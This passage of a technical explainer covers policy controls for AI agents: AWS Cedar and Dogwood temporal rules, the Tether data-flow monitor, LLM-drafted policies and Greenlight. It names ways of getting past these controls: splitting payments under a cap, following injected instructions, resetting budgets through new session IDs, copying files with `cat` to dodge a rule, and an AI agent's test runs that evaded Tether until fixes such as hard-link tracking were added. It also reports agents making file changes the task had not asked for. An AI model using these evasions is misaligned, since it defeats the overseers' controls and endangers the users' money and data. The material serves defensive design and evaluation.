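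HKU SPACE AI Hub therefore recommends interceptors for work that needs outside data and Cedar for whatever an administrator can express as a logical rule. In the location example, the function looks up a fact and the Cedar rule determines whether to allow the call, so an auditor can read the policy in Cedar. But the function in mgbec's example enforces the hourly limits itself, so an auditor who reads only the Cedar rules won't find those limits.

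## Rules that depend on earlier calls

A rule that caps each transfer at $500 will allow ten transfers of $400, totaling $4,000, because a plain Cedar rule checks each call without access to the others. An agent could produce this sequence by splitting a large payment, repeating a transfer it wrongly treats as failed, or following an injected instruction to stay under the cap. AWS introduced temporal policies to limit sequences like this.

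In Dogwood, AWS's extension of Cedar, a temporal policy is a permit or forbid with an extra `when temporal` block that refers to earlier events in the same policy session. A policy session is a group of calls that share a session ID. Permits and forbids combine as they do in Cedar.

### What the gateway records

AWS builds its examples on a gateway with three banking tools. The first, `get_account_balance`, takes a customer number and returns an account number and a balance. The second, `transfer_funds`, takes two account numbers and an amount, and the third lists an account's past transactions. Each call can leave up to two of three kinds of event in the session's history:

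| Event | When AgentCore records it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `request` | The engine authorizes the call | The arguments |
| `response` | The tool returns successfully | The arguments and the tool's output |
| `error` | The engine denies the call, or the tool returns an error | The arguments |

Every event also includes the caller, the gateway and the session ID, none of which the model can edit. According to AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026), agents can't see the policy logic or access the store that holds the history. The history can include calls to tools, other agents and models, but only if they go through the gateway.

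According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls*, the open-source interpreter combines the two languages by evaluating each temporal condition against the history, putting the result in a context field, and using Cedar to make the decision.

### The operators

Suppose the events in a session are e₁ to eₙ, at times t₁ to tₙ, and eₙ is the call now awaiting a decision. Dogwood's main operators then work as follows, where w is a length of time and A and B are conditions on events:

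| Operator | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `formerly within w` A | Some event eᵢ satisfies A, and tₙ − tᵢ ≤ w |
| A `since within w` B | Some event eᵢ satisfies B, tₙ − tᵢ ≤ w, and every event after eᵢ satisfies A |
| `count` | The number of matching events in the window |
| `sum` | The total of one field, such as the amount, over the matching events in the window |

`formerly` suits a prerequisite that stays valid for a while, and `since` suits one that a later event can cancel. AWS's rule for single-use approvals allows a transfer only if an approval was given in the past hour and no transfer has completed since that approval.

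AWS warns that a rule requiring two approvals can't ensure that they came from two different callers, because `count` only counts events. A gateway with authentication also keeps a separate history for each caller, so if a manager approves a sale with her own token, the approval won't be in the agent's session. In an AWS example that avoids this problem, the agent calls an approval tool, and the tool's output records the manager's decision in the agent's history. The rule permits a sale of shares only if that tool returned `approved: true` within the past hour for the same stock and the same number of shares.

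### A transfer only to an account the agent has looked up

A model can invent an account number or copy one from an attacker's message. This rule, shortened like the earlier ones, permits a transfer only if a lookup in the past hour returned the destination account:

```
permit (principal, action == "transfer_funds", resource == "funds-gateway")
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h get_account_balance::response {
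    output.accountId: context.input.toAccount
  }
};
```

The last condition compares the account number that the earlier lookup returned with an argument of the current call. Suppose the agent starts by requesting a transfer to account 789. The history contains no lookup, so the permit doesn't match and the engine denies the call. The agent then looks up a customer, the tool returns account 789, and AgentCore records the response. A second request for the same transfer now matches the permit and goes through. The engine would still deny a transfer to account 790, and after an hour it would also deny another transfer to 789.

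The rule works only if the lookup has its own permit and no broader permit covers transfers. Without its own permit, the lookup is denied, and AgentCore records a denied lookup as an error, which this condition never matches. If the gateway has a general permit that lets everyone use every tool, that permit allows the transfer whether or not the lookup happened.

This check is stronger than most checks on arguments, since it compares what the model wrote with what a tool returned. But it doesn't establish that the account belongs to the right person. If an attacker is also a customer of the bank, an injected message could give the agent the attacker's customer number. The agent would look up the attacker's account, and the transfer to it would satisfy the rule.

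An administrator also has to decide what counts as success. AWS's *Policy sessions and identity propagation* gives an example in which an agent may deploy software only after calling a test tool in the same session. A test run that ends normally but has three failed tests may well still produce a `response` event. A safer rule would therefore check a field in the tool's output, as the rule for share sales does.

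### A budget of $3,000 in five minutes

The second documented rule addresses the ten small transfers directly. Dogwood's notation for totals is long, so this is an outline:

```
forbid (principal, action == "transfer_funds", resource == "funds-gateway")
when temporal {
  sum of input.amount over transfer_funds::request within 5m >= 3000
};
```

A separate permit allows transfers in general, and the forbid overrides it once the total reaches 3,000. The total includes the call under consideration. With three transfers of $1,000 in quick succession, the engine decides as follows:

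| Transfer | Total including this one | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | Allow |
| Second | 2,000 | Allow |
| Third | 3,000 | Deny |

Because the condition uses `>=`, the most an agent can move in any five minutes is $2,999. A bank that wants to allow exactly $3,000 would use `>` instead. The agent that sends $400 at a time can make seven transfers, for a total of $2,800. The engine denies the eighth because it would bring the total to $3,200.

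AWS describes a denied call as an `error` event, not a `request`, so a denied transfer shouldn't count toward later totals. After the engine denies the third $1,000 transfer, the agent could still send $900. A transfer that the engine allows but the bank's system rejects does count, because AgentCore has already recorded its request. An agent that keeps retrying after a fault at the bank can therefore use up its budget without moving any money.

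The window also slides, so an agent that sends $2,999 every five minutes can move about $36,000 an hour without breaking the rule. A longer window prevents this, as in another AWS example that limits transfers to less than $60,000 in 24 hours. A bank could use both rules, the short one to stop bursts of transfers and the long one to limit the daily total.

### Requests, responses and calls in progress

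The budget rule adds up requests. If it added up responses, an agent could exceed the budget by sending several transfers at once. InfoQ repeats AWS's example of three simultaneous $2,000 transfers under a $5,000 cap. None has finished when the engine checks them, so a rule that sums responses has none to count and allows all three, moving $6,000. A rule that sums requests gets running totals of $2,000, $4,000 and $6,000, and denies the third transfer. Agents often make tool calls in parallel, so this could happen without an attacker.

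AWS gives the example of a cool-down rule, which forbids a transfer within a minute of the last one. The rule's condition has to match a `response`, because the history already includes the `request` for the call being checked. If the condition matched a `request`, that call would trigger the rule itself, and every transfer would be forbidden, including the first.

Matching on `response` fixes the cool-down, except that two transfers sent at the same moment would both pass because neither has finished. The rule for single-use approvals also matches responses, so one approval could cover two simultaneous transfers. For the cool-down, an administrator could prevent this by counting requests instead and forbidding a transfer when the count for the past minute exceeds one. The count includes the current call, so a single transfer passes with a count of one, but a second within the minute raises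 it to two and fails.

Responses also take a moment to reach the history after the tool finishes. An agent that requests the lookup and the transfer together, or one immediately after the other, may have its transfer refused even though the lookup succeeded. AWS advises developers to wait for each call to finish before making one that depends on it. This error blocks a legitimate transfer, which is safer than allowing a bad one.

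Rules can also depend on `error` events. AWS's example forbids transfers for three minutes after the engine denies a balance lookup, on the reasoning that a refused call may signal trouble. But AgentCore also records an `error` when a tool fails, so an ordinary fault in the lookup service would also block transfers.

### Quotas and changes to the rules

According to AWS, an engine can hold at most 25 temporal policies. Each can use at most three temporal operators and look back at most 24 hours, so it can't enforce a weekly or monthly budget. Making two tools mutually exclusive takes two forbid rules, one in each direction. Requiring a sequence of steps takes one permit rule for each step after the first.

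Temporal policies can control an agent's actions only if the gateway and all its targets are in the same AWS account and region. AWS offers the feature in 16 of the 21 regions it lists. Adding the first temporal policy to a working engine can break existing agents, because every later request to that engine without a session ID fails with a validation error.

Adding or changing a temporal policy ends open sessions. The next call in each one fails with error code 409, and the application has to start a new session with an empty history. AWS explains that the recorded history no longer matches the rules. If a bank lowers its transfer budget at noon, for example, every agent's running total goes back to zero. Agents also lose their earlier lookups and approvals and have to repeat them.

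### A new session resets the count

The application that calls the gateway chooses the session ID and sends it with each request. A caller who has used up a budget can therefore reset the total to zero by starting a new session. AWS states in its documentation that a session-based rate limit "is not a security control against a determined caller" and recommends it only for cooperative sessions. The budget rule has the same limitation, because its total covers only one session.

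The caller in this warning is usually the orchestrator, not the model. In an ordinary agent, the orchestrator sets the session ID in a header, so a prompt injection can't change it, just as it can't change the caller's token. When a request passes through a gateway to an agent on AgentCore's own hosting service and back to a gateway, AWS carries the ID in a signed token that nothing along the way can alter. The danger is greater if the agent can run its own code with the access token, because that code could send requests with new session IDs.

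A customer can also reset the count just by opening a second chat, because AWS recommends a new session ID for each conversation. An application can prevent this by deriving the ID from the user's identity, which AWS suggests for daily budgets. The session then continues across conversations and expires only after 24 hours without activity.

Longer sessions also cause problems. One of AWS's examples blocks messages to outside systems once an agent has read a patient's chart. With one session per user, reading a chart in the morning could block an unrelated message in the afternoon. The lookup rule also becomes looser, since an account that the agent looked up in one conversation is acceptable in another for the rest of the hour. Starting a new session lets a caller escape only those limits that allow an action when the history is empty. It doesn't help with the lookup rule, because a new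 session contains no lookups and the engine denies every transfer until the agent does a lookup.

On gateways with authentication, two callers who use the same session ID have separate histories, because AgentCore combines the ID with the caller's identity. Without authentication, they share one history, so one caller's transfers count against the other's limit.

### Rate limits tied to identity

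AgentCore's gateway has another kind of limit that a new session doesn't reset. AWS's *Add rate limits to a gateway* describes rate limits that group traffic by attributes such as a claim in the caller's token or an IAM identity. They can also group it by tool name, so an administrator can set a separate limit on each user's transfers. A request must pass every rate limit that applies to it. According to AWS's *Configure rate limits for AI traffic on AgentCore gateway* (2026), the gateway checks these limits before AWS's own service quotas, and the lower of the two applies.

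Rate limits count requests, model tokens or open connections, and can't add up money. Combined with a cap on the amount of each call, they still limit the total. For example, a user who can make at most five transfers in a period, each of at most $500, can move at most $2,500 in that period, however many sessions the user opens.

The limits fail open by default, so a request goes ahead if the rate-limit service is unavailable or the gateway can't find the claim it needs. AWS warns customers not to rely on rate limits alone as a security boundary. Neither feature of the gateway therefore gives a bank a firm daily limit on each customer's transfers. The bank's transfer system is a better place to enforce that limit because it has the full record of payments, including those made without an agent.

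### Running Dogwood outside AgentCore

AWS published Dogwood under the Apache 2.0 licence, so anyone can use the language without AgentCore. But AWS released the reference interpreter for exploring and testing Dogwood, not for production. According to InfoQ, a company using it in production would need to add trustworthy timestamps, authenticated events, consistent names for tools and fields, durable storage and a log of decisions. It would also have to keep each customer's history separate and decide how long to keep records that may contain account numbers or medical details.

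If an attacker can insert a false lookup into the history, the transfer rule will permit a payment to any account. If the clock is wrong, the budget rule will add up the wrong transfers. In AgentCore, AWS operates the event store, and the customer mainly has to manage session IDs.

AWS has since announced on its Open Source Blog a Dogwood Local Engine, which applies temporal rules to agent actions, and Strands Box, a sandbox that also uses Dogwood. Unlike plain Cedar rules, temporal conditions can still take longer to evaluate as the history grows, and Cedar's tools for proving facts about rules don't support them. AWS cites this lack of support as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

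*Cedar as the policy language in OpenShell* (Raman, 2026) lists a path to temporal policies among the reasons for adopting Cedar in OpenShell, NVIDIA's sandbox for agents.

### Tracking the data instead of the calls

Dogwood's history shows which tools an agent called, but not where the data went afterwards. This matters most for agents that run shell commands, because a single command can read, copy and send many files. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor, developed mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, that tracks where the data goes in such agents.

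In one example, a company wants to keep its server inventory off an outside website but lets its agent upload status reports there. The agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites the report file with the inventory, and uploads the file again. The two upload commands are identical, but the monitor should allow only the first.

Tether runs each command on a temporary layer over the file system and holds outgoing network requests at a proxy. It traces system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, and translates them into 11 types of action, such as a copy or an upload. Every file has a label, in this example Public or Sensitive. When the agent copies the inventory over the report, the report's label becomes Sensitive. One rule lets the agent upload only Public files to this site, so Tether refuses the second upload. If the rules allow everything the command did, Tether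 makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests; otherwise it discards both.

A Cedar rule has to treat the two uploads alike, so if it allows the report file by name, both succeed. Dogwood can distinguish them if the agent copies files with a dedicated tool, because the copy event then records the source and destination. A rule can forbid uploading a file that the agent copied from the inventory in the past 24 hours and hasn't rewritten since. If the agent uses a general shell tool instead, the event contains only the text of the command. The rule must then match the exact copy command, and an agent can bypass it by copying the file with `cat`.

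Longer routes are harder for Dogwood. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and from there to the report, catching it takes another rule that links the two copies. Sistla and colleagues calculate how many patterns an administrator would need. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k steps, the number is

m + m² + … + mᵏ

With three kinds of action and chains of up to three steps, there are 3 + 9 + 27 = 39 patterns. An AgentCore engine can hold 25 temporal policies. If each step took one operator, the limit of three operators would rule out longer chains. A single broad rule could block uploads of any file written after the agent read the inventory. That would catch chains of every length but also block harmless reports, much as AWS's rule for patient charts blocks every later message. Tether needs only its one rule because the label passes to each copy.

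This comparison relies on written examples because Sistla and colleagues couldn't run Dogwood with Strands Box on their benchmarks, as its built-in shell doesn't support arbitrary programs. The example also suits Tether. A bank transfer wouldn't, because it happens on a remote system, where local tracing can't track the money, and Tether doesn't yet keep counts or totals. Dogwood suits a transfer budget better, while Tether is better for confidential files on a machine where an agent can run any program.

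To test Tether, Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks. Some of the runs included a harmful side task. They compared Tether with Auto Mode, a monitor in Anthropic's Claude Code that uses a language model to review proposed actions. They ran Auto Mode both with its default rules and with Tether's rules added to its instructions.

| Monitor | Attacks blocked, of 344 | Harmless runs blocked, of 1,590 |
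|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode with Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 100% applies only to runs in which Tether could trace and model every action. The sample excludes runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but can't yet follow in detail. It also excludes attacks that break no rule about data flow, such as adding malicious code to a file the agent is allowed to edit. Sistla and colleagues estimate that 28.2% of the runs in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require a judgement about content that no formal monitor can make. They refined the rules on benchmark runs, so a company may get worse results on new tasks.

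In a separate test, an AI agent tried to get past the monitor on ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero as Sistla and colleagues fixed the gaps it exposed. One gap was that the monitor did not track hard links, which can give one file two names.

The tracing noticeably slowed the researchers' experiments, though they give no figure and expect faster tools to help. The rules also took work to write, and the final policy has 24, plus lists of permitted files and hosts for each task. Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task hadn't asked for, which a company might want to stop anyway. Another 17 were blocked because of commands such as a search through every folder, which opens secret files even if the agent has no use for them. At the overall rate, Tether would interrupt about 47 runs a day for a team with 1,000 harmless runs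 a day.

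## Writing rules in plain language and checking them by proof

Many people who set a company's refund policy can't write Cedar or Dogwood. AgentCore therefore lets an administrator describe a rule in English and has a language model draft the formal version. Because the draft may not match what the administrator meant, AgentCore checks it against the schema and then runs Cedar Analysis, a set of tools that turn rules into logical formulas and prove facts about all possible requests.

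### The authoring loop

Suppose the retailer's administrator types "Gold and Platinum customers can have refunds of up to $1,000". The loop that AWS describes on its security blog would handle this sentence as follows:

1. The language model drafts a Cedar rule.
2. AgentCore validates the draft against the gateway's schema, which catches unknown tools and arguments and mismatched types.
3. Cedar Analysis looks for rules that allow everything, refuse everything or contain impossible conditions.
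4. If step 2 or 3 finds an error, the description of the error goes back to the model, which drafts the rule again.

One of AWS's examples contains a mistake that a model could easily make with this sentence. In shortened form, the rule is:

```
permit (principal, action == "ProcessRefund", resource)
when { tier == "Gold" && tier == "Platinum" }
unless { refundAmount > 1000 };
```

In the draft, the English "and" has become `&&`, so the rule applies only to a customer who is in both tiers at once. The draft passes step 2 because the refund tool exists and the tier is text. Step 3 shows that the rule can never allow a refund, and the model can then replace `&&` with `||`, which means "or". AWS notes that people make this mistake too.

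Cedar Analysis runs again when the administrator attaches the rules to a gateway. This time it examines the whole set, since two rules that make sense separately may conflict. If it finds an error, the operation fails and AWS returns a description of the problem.

AWS says the loop significantly improves the accuracy of the drafts, but its post gives no figures. Classmethod's *[Update] Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore #AWSreInvent*, from December 2025, describes an early outside trial. The tester asked for a policy that made orders viewable but prohibited creating or updating them, and the service produced a permit for viewing and a forbid for the other two actions. With no other rules in place, the forbid is redundant because default deny already blocks creation and updates, but it would matter if someone later added a broad permit. The tester found the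 feature convenient for first drafts but was unsure how much it could handle.

### How the analysis works

Cedar Analysis turns each rule into a formula that is true for exactly the requests that the rule matches. It then passes a question about the formula to a solver, a program that either finds values that make a formula true or proves that no such values exist. A proof about a refund rule covers every amount, customer tier and order, while a test covers only the particular amounts tried, such as $200 and $900.

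In logical notation, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not", the main questions look like this:

| Question | What the solver looks for | Meaning if it finds nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Can rule R ever match? | R | The rule has no effect |
| Does R leave out any call to its tool? | ¬R | The rule matches every call |
| Does permit P still allow anything despite forbid F? | P ∧ ¬F | The forbid cancels the permit |
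| Does an edit allow anything new? | New ∧ ¬Old | The edit allows no additional calls |

The Gold and Platinum rule fails the first check. Its formula requires the tier to equal two different words at once, so no request can satisfy it, whatever the amount.

AWS's next example fails the second check. It permits bulk discounts if the order quantity is at least 100, if it is below 100, or if the customer is Platinum. Every order meets one of the first two conditions, so the rule allows every bulk discount. Such a rule is usually too broad, but an administrator may want one. The emergency stop described earlier, for instance, matches every call.

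In the third example, one rule permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, and another forbids refunds below $500 for Gold and Platinum customers. Every refund below $100 is also below $500, so the second rule blocks everything the first permits. Larger refunds to Gold customers also fail, because no rule permits them. The analysis detects the conflict but can't tell which rule is wrong. Whoever wrote the second rule may have meant to forbid refunds *above* $500, or may have wanted to suspend small refunds and forgotten about the older permit.

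Cedar Analysis can also compare two versions of a set of rules. In AWS's example, a rule permits bulk discounts on orders of at least 50 units unless they include limited-edition products. An administrator edits the exception so that it applies only if the order includes limited-edition products and has more than 200 units. This adds a condition, so the edit looks stricter. Let q be the quantity and L mean that the order includes limited-edition products:

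- Old rule: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬L
- New rule: q ≥ 50 ∧ ¬(L ∧ q > 200)
- Allowed only by the new rule: q ≥ 50 ∧ L ∧ q ≤ 200

The edit therefore allows limited-edition discounts on orders of 50 to 200 units. AWS gives the example of an order for 73 units, which the old rule refused. The solver finds no order that the old rule allowed and the new one refuses. AWS's comparison tool reports the result for each action, marking the discount "More permissive" and the unchanged refund rule "Equivalent". An administrator who meant to tighten the discount rule would see that the edit had loosened it. The tool is open source, so a company can run it on every proposed change.

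### What the author meant

AWS's rule for John passes all the checks above, even though it wrongly refuses a refund of exactly $500. The rule names a real tool, compares a number with a number, matches some requests but not others, and has no other rule to conflict with. The April 2026 version of AWS's page on Cedar policies gives the limit as "$500 or less" before the code and as less than $500 after it, and the rule doesn't show which limit the company wants.

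A solver can catch the mistake only if someone states the intended limit separately. If the company requires that John be able to refund any amount up to and including $500, the solver can look for a refund that the requirement covers and the rule refuses:

amount ≤ 500 ∧ ¬(amount < 500)

The only solution is 500. But this requirement is also a formal rule, so a person who confuses "less than" with "at most" could make the same mistake in both. The check is more useful if someone else writes the requirement. Here, a single test with a refund of exactly $500 would also reveal the problem.

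According to AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, validation doesn't confirm that a policy matches what its author meant, and the owner of the original document has to judge this. To help the owner do so, the service returns each generated rule next to the sentence it came from.

### Translating a document into Dogwood

The service described in that post turns whole documents into rules, including rules about earlier calls. It first splits the document into individual requirements and sets aside those that Dogwood can't express. A model translates the rest, and Dogwood's command-line tools check each result. If the tools reject a rule, the model uses the error messages to try again, up to a limited number of times.

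Setting requirements aside before translation prevents the model from turning an impossible instruction into a rule that passes validation but enforces something else. AWS gives an example of each of the four common kinds:

| Instruction | Why Dogwood can't enforce it |
|---|---|
| Act in the customer's best financial interest | It describes no particular action or condition |
| Remove Social Security numbers from a dispute before storing it | The engine can refuse a call but can't edit it |
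| Refuse wire transfers on weekends and federal holidays | Dogwood has no weekdays or holiday calendar |
| Limit each customer to ten transfers a day across all sessions | The recorded history covers only one session |

The final check is weaker than the one in the Cedar loop. It confirms that a rule is well formed and that its names exist in the schema, but Cedar Analysis doesn't support temporal conditions, so a temporal rule that can never match could pass.

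AWS's examples show that a rule written in English can leave a lot unspecified. In one, a bank requires a supervisor's approval within the last 30 minutes for any refund above $500. The generated rule checks that the approval was for the same charge. But the approval tool takes only a charge number, so the approval doesn't specify an amount. It also stays valid for 30 minutes, so one approval could cover two refunds on the same charge. The bank may not want either of these, but the English sentence doesn't exclude them.

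It also matters whether a requirement is written as a permit or a forbid. AWS's service translated the approval requirement as a forbid with an exception. It used a permit with a condition for a similar requirement, that the agent not make a transfer unless it has verified the customer's identity in the past 15 minutes. As with the lookup rule in the previous section, a broader permit would let an unverified transfer through. A forbid with an exception for verified customers would block the transfer despite the broader permit.

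In a third example, an agent may attempt at most three refunds per account in an hour. The rule counts `request` events, which according to the post include refunds the engine denied. But AWS's description of event types, covered in the previous section, implies that they don't, because AgentCore records a denied call as an `error`. If denied calls count, an agent that keeps retrying prolongs its own block; otherwise, the block ends as soon as one of the three earlier refunds is more than an hour old. The rule passes validation under either interpretation, so a bank that relies on it should test what happens after a denial.

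AWS advises rule authors to specify whether they mean attempts or successes, give an exact time window, and name what a limit applies to, such as an account or a caller. They should also word thresholds carefully, because "more than three" and "at least three" differ by one action.

### How often models write the correct policy

*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) measured how well current models write policies without such checks. Each model received a requirement in English and a schema, and had one attempt to write a Cedar policy. The 375 test scenarios covered 44 domains and included conditions such as roles, spending thresholds and exceptions.

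The researchers judged each policy against a hidden plan of three types of check. A ceiling check fails if the policy allows anything beyond a stated bound. A floor check fails if the policy refuses anything it should allow. A liveness check requires at least one legitimate request to succeed. A solver tested every check, and a policy counted as correct only if it was valid Cedar and passed them all. A floor check would catch AWS's refund mistake if it required the policy to allow a refund of exactly $500.

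| Model | Valid Cedar | Correct policy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.9% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 45.1% | 2.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on examples | 99.2% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained further with RAISE | 99.2% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained with RAISE | 99.7% | 48.0% |

A schema check would have accepted nearly all the policies from GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, although about two thirds were wrong. Most were partly right. Claude Opus 5's policies passed an average of 73% of the checks per scenario, but one wrong exception can make a policy allow a payment it should block.

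For example, suppose a company lets its finance managers make payments only in business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, except when the manager is on the corporate network. That exception should lift only the approval requirement. A model might instead write it as a separate permit, which is valid Cedar but also lets managers on the corporate network make payments at midnight.

Zhou and colleagues trained two small open models, first on 4,386 correct policies and then with solver feedback on 1,039 further scenarios. If all eight of a model's attempts at a scenario failed, they gave it descriptions of up to four of the most commonly failed checks, along with any available counterexamples, and had it try again. They then adjusted the training so that the model would learn to write the correct policy without these hints. The second stage added 4 percentage points for the smaller model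 and 1.6 for the larger one. Five other ways of using the solver's feedback added at most 0.8 points, and several made the results worse. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

Another of their experiments is closer to AgentCore's authoring loop. After its first stage of training, the smaller model wrote a correct policy for 42.9% of the scenarios. Asking it for a repair raised that figure by 2 points when the researchers told it only that it had failed, and to 64.0% when they gave it the failed checks and counterexamples. That detailed feedback came from a plan that stated what each policy should allow. AgentCore's loop has only general checks, such as whether a rule can ever match, so its feedback may well help less.

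The low scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 don't measure how often AWS's service makes mistakes. The models had a brief prompt and no feedback, and many of the requirements were more complicated than a refund cap. An automated pipeline generated the hidden plans, and people and language models reviewed only a sample, so some policies marked wrong could be reasonable readings of an ambiguous sentence. Since the same pipeline produced the training data, the trained models may have learned its interpretations. On a separately built benchmark, the trained models wrote correct policies for 43.4% and 52.5% of the scenarios, but the researchers didn't test the two larger commercial models on it.

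Results were much better when the tools stayed the same. Zhou and colleagues trained the smaller model on 1,024 cases from one invented organization with six actions, such as reading and approving documents. On 256 new combinations of requirements, its share of correct policies rose from 7.8% to 94.9%. A company with a stable set of tools might achieve similar results, but it would first need about a thousand verified examples.

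### Translating an 88-rule medical policy

Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, tried a similar authoring loop on a full policy document of 88 rules for an agent that works with electronic medical records. Hong and colleagues had written the document with help from GPT-5.2 for an earlier study, and had coded checks for 23 of the rules by hand.

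In the new study, Gemini 3 Pro drafted the Cedar rules. Cedar's tools checked them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules with no real effect, and returned errors to the model up to three times. Gemini 2.5 Flash then checked whether the rules matched the original text. The written policy lacked some restrictions found in the code of Hong and colleagues' tool server, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 convert those too.

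The researchers replayed recorded agent runs from MedAgentBench, a test of medical agents, and counted the runs in which the Cedar rules would have blocked something. The agents used plain web requests, separate tools for each task, or those tools with the hand-coded checks added:

| Tasks | Agent's tools | All runs blocked | Runs with an attempted write blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Web requests | 91 of 300 | 89 of 89 |
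| Ordinary | Separate tools | 173 of 300 | 79 of 84 |
| Ordinary | Tools with hand-coded checks | 167 of 300 | 85 of 86 |
| Adversarial | Web requests | 36 of 50 | 34 of 34 |
| Adversarial | Separate tools | 41 of 50 | 33 of 33 |
| Adversarial | Tools with hand-coded checks | 42 of 49 | 32 of 32 |

Mondl and colleagues treat a high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 hand-coded checks do. They write that their block rate is consistently higher than the violation rate Hong and colleagues found, but in the runs with web requests it is lower, at 30.3% against 39.0% on ordinary tasks and 72% against 78% on adversarial ones.

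A more serious problem is that the ordinary tasks contained no attacks. Across the three setups, the rules blocked 253 of the 259 ordinary runs in which an agent tried to change a record. A single rule forbidding all changes would have blocked all 259. The block rate therefore doesn't show whether a translation is accurate or far too strict.

The two rules that most often blocked calls required the agent to restate the patient's identity and to get confirmation before changing a record. MedAgentBench has no safety policy of its own, so its agents may have had no instruction to do either. The study reports no accuracy figure for the translation, so the rules may be faithful to a demanding policy or stricter than the policy. It also doesn't measure how many tasks an agent could still complete under the rules. Of the 29 rules that blocked calls, 14 came from the server's code rather than the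 written policy, so the totals don't measure the translation alone. Mondl and colleagues warn that developers may turn off protections that are too restrictive.

### Greenlight

AWS's Greenlight, in preview since December 2026, drafts rules from a wider range of company records. According to Pogorelec, a team first decides which tools and network destinations its agent may use, since Greenlight blocks all others by default. The team then selects material for a language model to read, such as business data, procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls. The model can also use data from AWS Context, a product that gives agents information about how a business operates.

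After the model drafts the rules, Greenlight uses automated reasoning to look for conflicts and for ways the agent could reach resources outside its approved access. Before accepting a change, the team can see which scenarios and recorded calls it would block. Once the rules are running on an AgentCore gateway or in Strands Box, the team can supply records of recent agent activity, and Greenlight proposes updates for approval. Developers can start the process by typing "govern my agent" in a coding assistant such as Claude Code, Codex or AWS's Kiro.

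Replaying recorded calls could catch mistakes that the proofs miss. If the retailer's logs include a refund of exactly $500, the team would see that the rule for John blocks it. A rule that stopped nearly every change to a medical record would also be obvious. But a replay can't reveal a harmful call that no agent has tried. Past calls may also be a poor guide to what the rules should allow. If an agent has been issuing refunds that are too large, a model that drafts rules from its logs might write rules that allow them.

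The analyst Frank Dickson told CBINEWS that Greenlight's solver checks the different orders in which an agent could call its tools for any sequence that breaks a rule. That would provide the sequence analysis that Dogwood's own validation lacks. Greenlight also looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. For example, an agent that can both read a retailer's customer records and send email to any address could leak the records. Millward likewise reports that Greenlight checks for gaps in the rules and for risky combinations of access.

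A proof is valuable because it covers every scenario in the solver's model of the system, but it doesn't cover what the model leaves out. Some descriptions of these proofs are misleading. For example, Wheatley reports AWS as saying that if a policy holds in one scenario, companies can trust it in any situation and need to test each rule only once, but success in one scenario doesn't prove that the policy holds in others.

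According to Dickson, AWS openly documents these assumptions and limits. The analysis assumes that tools report their actions correctly, so it can't account for an identity check that wrongly returns "verified". A rule written for one spelling of a value doesn't cover another spelling. The access check covers only the gateway and hosting environment that the customer specifies, and doesn't prove that the agent can't reach a different gateway. Some checks are inconclusive.

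None of the launch reports includes a test of how accurately Greenlight drafts rules or how many conflicts it finds. Its early users mostly describe how they plan to use it. LoanLogics, which sells software for auditing mortgages, wants to check its agents against thousands of lender policies, and Delta Air Lines intends to check that its agents follow airline rules. Shashi Bellamkonda, the other analyst in CBINEWS's report, says it will take time to see how well Greenlight handles messy real workflows. He also notes that AWS hasn't published terms for exporting rules to another vendor's system.

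Dickson recommends running new rules in log-only mode first and naming a person responsible for each one. If Greenlight reports that a rule is verified under certain assumptions, the company should check those assumptions itself. Until the rules have a good record, he would also keep a person involved in any action that can't be undone.

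## Rules that rest on a model's judgement

Suppose the retailer's agent can email customers, and the retailer wants to keep phone numbers out of those emails. A Cedar rule can search an email's text only with wildcards, which can't distinguish a phone number from an order number. A Cedar rule also can't limit refunds to what the customer asked for, because the request that the engine evaluates doesn't include the conversation.

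Vendors use models to enforce instructions that can't be written as comparisons of a call's fields. In AgentCore, a classifier scores a piece of text, and a Cedar rule compares the score with a threshold. Google has a language model, known as a judge model, read each proposed call and make the decision itself. Both designs bring back some of the unpredictability that policy engines are meant to remove.

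### A classifier's score in a Cedar rule

AgentCore's classifiers come from Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, a service that screens text. There are three kinds, which look for harmful content, for prompt attacks such as injection, and for sensitive information such as phone numbers and passwords. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* explains that the classifiers only detect and score, and leave the threshold and the response to the caller. A guardrail condition puts both into a rule. This is AWS's example, shortened:

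```
forbid (principal, action == "MyTarget", resource == "my-gateway")
when guardrails {
  ContentFilter(["VIOLENCE"], [context.input.userMessage])
    ["VIOLENCE"].confidenceScore > 0.7
};
```

Jinno (2026) explains in *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* that when a call arrives, AgentCore sends the named field, here `userMessage`, to the classifier, adds the returned score to the facts the engine can read, and then evaluates the rule. The rule must name a particular action because the fields available for checking differ between tools.

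According to AWS's *Score definitions*, the harmful-content and prompt-attack classifiers return only six values: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. AWS's *Safeguard your agentic AI applications with the Amazon Bedrock Guardrails InvokeGuardrailChecks API* gives scores for some sample messages. With a threshold of 0.7, and a permit that otherwise allows the call, they lead to these decisions:

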